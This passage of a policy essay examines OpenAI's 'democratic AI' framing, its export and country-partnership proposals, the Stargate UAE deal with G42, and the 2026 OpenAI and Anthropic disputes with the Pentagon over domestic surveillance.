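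In the 2023 text, OpenAI also gave an early version of the remedy, writing that wide access to AI would lead to "decentralized power". But it said it was becoming more cautious about releasing its systems as they got closer to AGI, and would need "more caution than many users would like". By February 2025 Altman had drawn nearly the opposite lesson, that the approach of AGI was a reason to move towards empowerment.

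OpenAI also cited surveillance that year as a reason not to stop AI development altogether. In *Governance of superintelligence*, it wrote that preventing superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

### The race with authoritarian countries

In a July 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed, Altman turned the contrast into a choice between groups of countries, claiming that there is "no third option". He warned that the American lead was not secure because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*).

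The op-ed explains more about surveillance than the essay does. Altman argued that if authoritarian regimes took the lead in AI, they would force American and other companies to hand over user data and develop "new ways of spying on their own citizens", according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). This argument is only partly convincing, because a government can demand data from any company operating on its territory, whoever leads in AI, and Chinese police were buying effective face recognition years before ChatGPT. A lead probably matters more for the other threat Altman mentioned, cyberweapons aimed at foreign countries.

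He asked for four things:

- better security, to stop hackers stealing model weights and training data
- many more data centres and power plants
- clear American rules on AI exports and foreign investment
- new international bodies to set norms, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

These are jobs for governments and companies. The op-ed comes closest to individual empowerment when Altman recommends making open-source models available to developers in partner countries, but his stated reason is that this would strengthen the coalition's advantage.

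### What "democratic" means in the policy papers

Four weeks before "Three Observations", OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025). It defines democratic AI by three principles. The first is a free market with fair competition. The second is freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, as long as they follow common-sense safety standards. The third is preventing governments from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens", or to coerce other states.

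This definition covers both halves of Altman's later passage and improves on it in one respect, because the third principle applies to any government. But OpenAI's requests have little to do with that principle. It wanted the federal government to help American companies export their best models to allies, and to limit exports to adversaries. It also proposed that companies be exempt from state laws on the same risks if they voluntarily let national security agencies test their models. None of its proposals on security and regulation would restrict what an American agency may do with AI.

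OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, signed by its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), has the same definition and repeats Altman's first two observations about the economics of AI almost word for word. Lehane added the phrase "freedom of intelligence", meaning people's freedom to use and benefit from AGI. He wanted to protect this freedom from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". He asked for the right to train models on copyrighted material and for relief from state AI laws, at a time when state legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills.

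Under Lehane's proposal for export controls, a government might need to do little to count as "democratic". He would have sorted countries into three tiers. Tier I would include American allies and countries that commit to democratic AI principles. Tier II would be only for countries with a record of letting restricted chips leak to China or its partners. Tier III, for China and a few aligned countries, would get nothing. A friendly autocracy that guarded its chips well could therefore qualify for Tier I as an ally. Lehane did suggest one direct safeguard against repression, a ban on using Tier I data centres for the military or intelligence missions of human rights violators.

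In May 2025 OpenAI began promoting democratic AI abroad. Under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI (2025) offered to help governments build data centres, give their citizens a customised ChatGPT and set up funds for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the data-centre project it had announced with President Trump in January. The company again listed preventing governments from using AI "to amass control" among its democratic principles, and said that working closely with the US government was the best way to spread them. In a companion paper on security, OpenAI sets three main goals: extending its technology leadership, building a coalition for American-built AI, and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America.

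The essay calls for giving power to individuals, while the policy papers mainly call for an American lead in AI, sustained by infrastructure and exports. The two aims sometimes coincide. When OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, its *Open weights and AI for all* presented them as a way to keep AI from being "concentrated in the hands of the few" and also to build the world's AI "on US-led rails". But a country's AI can run entirely on American chips and models while its people have no say in how their government uses it.

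The emphasis moved back towards individuals in early 2026. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published in January, promises to put "a lot of power into people's hands" and says that every person, business and country needs a share of computing power. Its argument is economic, about the gap between what AI can do and what people get from it, and it does not mention authoritarian governments. In India the next month, Altman warned against concentrating advanced AI in a single company or nation, and against giving up liberty for technological breakthroughs, according to Business Today. That nation could be the United States, so the warning fits awkwardly with a policy of extending the American lead.

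### Stargate in the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI's first partner under the programme was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The UAE would invest in Stargate sites in the United States, enable ChatGPT nationwide, and use OpenAI's tools in government, energy, healthcare and other sectors. OpenAI described the programme as "rooted in democratic values", but the UAE announcement sets no limits on surveillance.

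MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* notes that Freedom House and Human Rights Watch place the UAE among the worst countries for political rights, citing arbitrary detention and the repression of dissent. It also cites analysts who think the government wants AI for surveillance, but that is a judgement about motives. None of the accounts discussed here shows the Abu Dhabi cluster being used to watch anyone.

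Who runs the site matters, because an operator may be able to notice abuse and stop it. Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* reports that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it together, but the Emirati company G42 will build it. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) identifies G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, as the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. An investment vehicle backed by G42 also bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

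Albergotti reported that OpenAI and G42 were developing a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Residents would still have the global ChatGPT, but OpenAI planned to apply local content bans to it and tell users when it did.

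OpenAI's main reply is that engagement works better than isolation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has argued that working with non-democratic governments can push them towards openness, according to Red Hot Cyber. He also said the programme helps countries determine their own future in AI (Fortune, 2025). In a statement included in a June 2026 Amnesty International document, OpenAI (2026) added that its usage policies prohibit mass domestic surveillance in all deployments.

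Kwon could be right about openness, but the changes reported so far are to the chatbot, not to Emirati law. Residents may still benefit. Albergotti expects AI to be harder for governments to control than social media, especially once open models run on phones. But the UAE is a good example of how a country can follow both of Altman's paths at once. Its people get wider access to AI, on terms their government helps to set, and the government gets a great deal of computing power.

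### The Pentagon and domestic surveillance

The other hard case is a democracy, the United States. In early 2026 Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic wanted its contracts to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It did not object to lawful foreign intelligence work.

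In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why obeying the law would not be enough to prevent mass surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life" for everyone. He thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

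The Pentagon insisted on being able to use AI for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, Common Dreams reported. This position has a serious democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. That argument is much weaker where the law has a gap, because neither voters nor legislators have really approved the practice.

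On 26 February Amodei refused the demand. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either point, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

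OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Amodei's refusal. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance as a red line and prints the relevant clauses. The original text allowed "all lawful purposes", but it required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment and several named laws, and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". That wording did not bar the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, and such data was Amodei's main example.

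After a weekend of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement on 2 March. Under the new text, consistent with applicable laws, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the original agreement had left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

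The amendment closes the most obvious gap, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asks what happens to Americans whose data turns up incidentally in a large dataset. For example, an agency that reads a foreigner's messages will also read those of any American who writes back. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* adds that American governments have previously stretched the meaning of "legal" to cover sweeping surveillance.

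OpenAI says it doesn't rely on the contract alone. The models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards and classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The company says the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stood when it was signed, so a later change in the law would not loosen it. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could terminate the agreement, though that protection looks fragile after what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation and asked it to offer all AI companies the same terms.

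The courts have split over Anthropic's punishment, partly because the Pentagon made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief. In March a California judge temporarily blocked one. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the other, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

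Anthropic won again in California in late August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the ruling did not cover the designation before the Washington court, where the government argued in early September that the two cases raised different issues.

The designations followed Anthropic's insistence on limits, which gives other suppliers a reason to accept "all lawful purposes" without asking for exceptions.

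### Barak's warning about democracies

Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who had reviewed drafts of Altman's essay, gave his own views in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, published in March 2026. He imagines AI agents staffing the tax agency and warns that an elected government could use AI to watch its own citizens. Barak recalls that such control used to take many people. In East Germany, one percent of the population served as informants, on top of the secret police's full-time staff. He is especially worried about classified work, since the public might never have learned of the NSA's overreach without the whistleblower Edward Snowden.

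He cautiously supports OpenAI's agreement and wants companies to track AI-enabled mass surveillance as they track the risk of bioweapons. But he points out that the contract doesn't cover domestic agencies such as the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and doesn't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. The domestic agencies would be the more obvious worry for many Americans.

Barak also argues that safeguards needn't be perfect, because mass surveillance requires so many queries. If a filter caught one forbidden query in a thousand, an operation that made a million queries would still set off about a thousand alerts. This works if the filter's misses are fairly random, but a filter that never classifies the task as surveillance could miss all million queries.

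By July 2026 OpenAI's official position had moved closer to Barak's. In its principles for national security work, the company wrote that powerful AI in the hands of "any government" risks concentrating power. It also accepted that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and said that being an ally was not enough to qualify as a partner. The principles rule out "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic monitoring, and using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights. Because of the word "or", legal authority alone would not excuse unconstrained monitoring, but a programme with legal authority and modest constraints might pass. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies the principles to the existing Pentagon deal and backs legislation on domestic surveillance.

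### Is "democratic AI" a sales pitch?

Many critics think the "democratic AI" label mostly serves OpenAI's business. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, points to Altman's Senate testimony the day after OpenAI for Countries launched. Altman said "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to services like ChatGPT. Hendrix also doubts that partnership with the US government makes AI democratic, because he thinks American democracy is itself faltering. OpenAI clearly has a commercial interest in global expansion, which Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) called one key to making the company's huge investments pay off.

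Other critics focus on regulation. Fortune (2025) noted how often OpenAI invoked China in its March submission while asking for protection from state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Star-Spangled AI* that the Economic Blueprint rejects the need for government oversight. That is too strong, because OpenAI did propose voluntary federal testing of models, though companies that took part would be exempt from some state rules. In 2023, OpenAI had supported independent audits before new releases and said major governments should have insight into the largest training runs.

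In its defence, OpenAI argues that spreading American AI spreads freedom. Lehane said the aim was to "create freedoms for individuals", according to FOX Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. In its July 2026 principles, the company argued that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves and to learn how to govern it, and should not go without it while their adversaries use it.

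A profitable policy can still be a good one, so critics can't show much about OpenAI's policy by pointing to its motives. We could learn more from what OpenAI gives up when its democratic principles cost it money. It may have given up a little by keeping the Pentagon's intelligence agencies out of its first agreement, although it left room for a later deal. OpenAI went ahead in the UAE even though its principles conflicted with its financial interests there.
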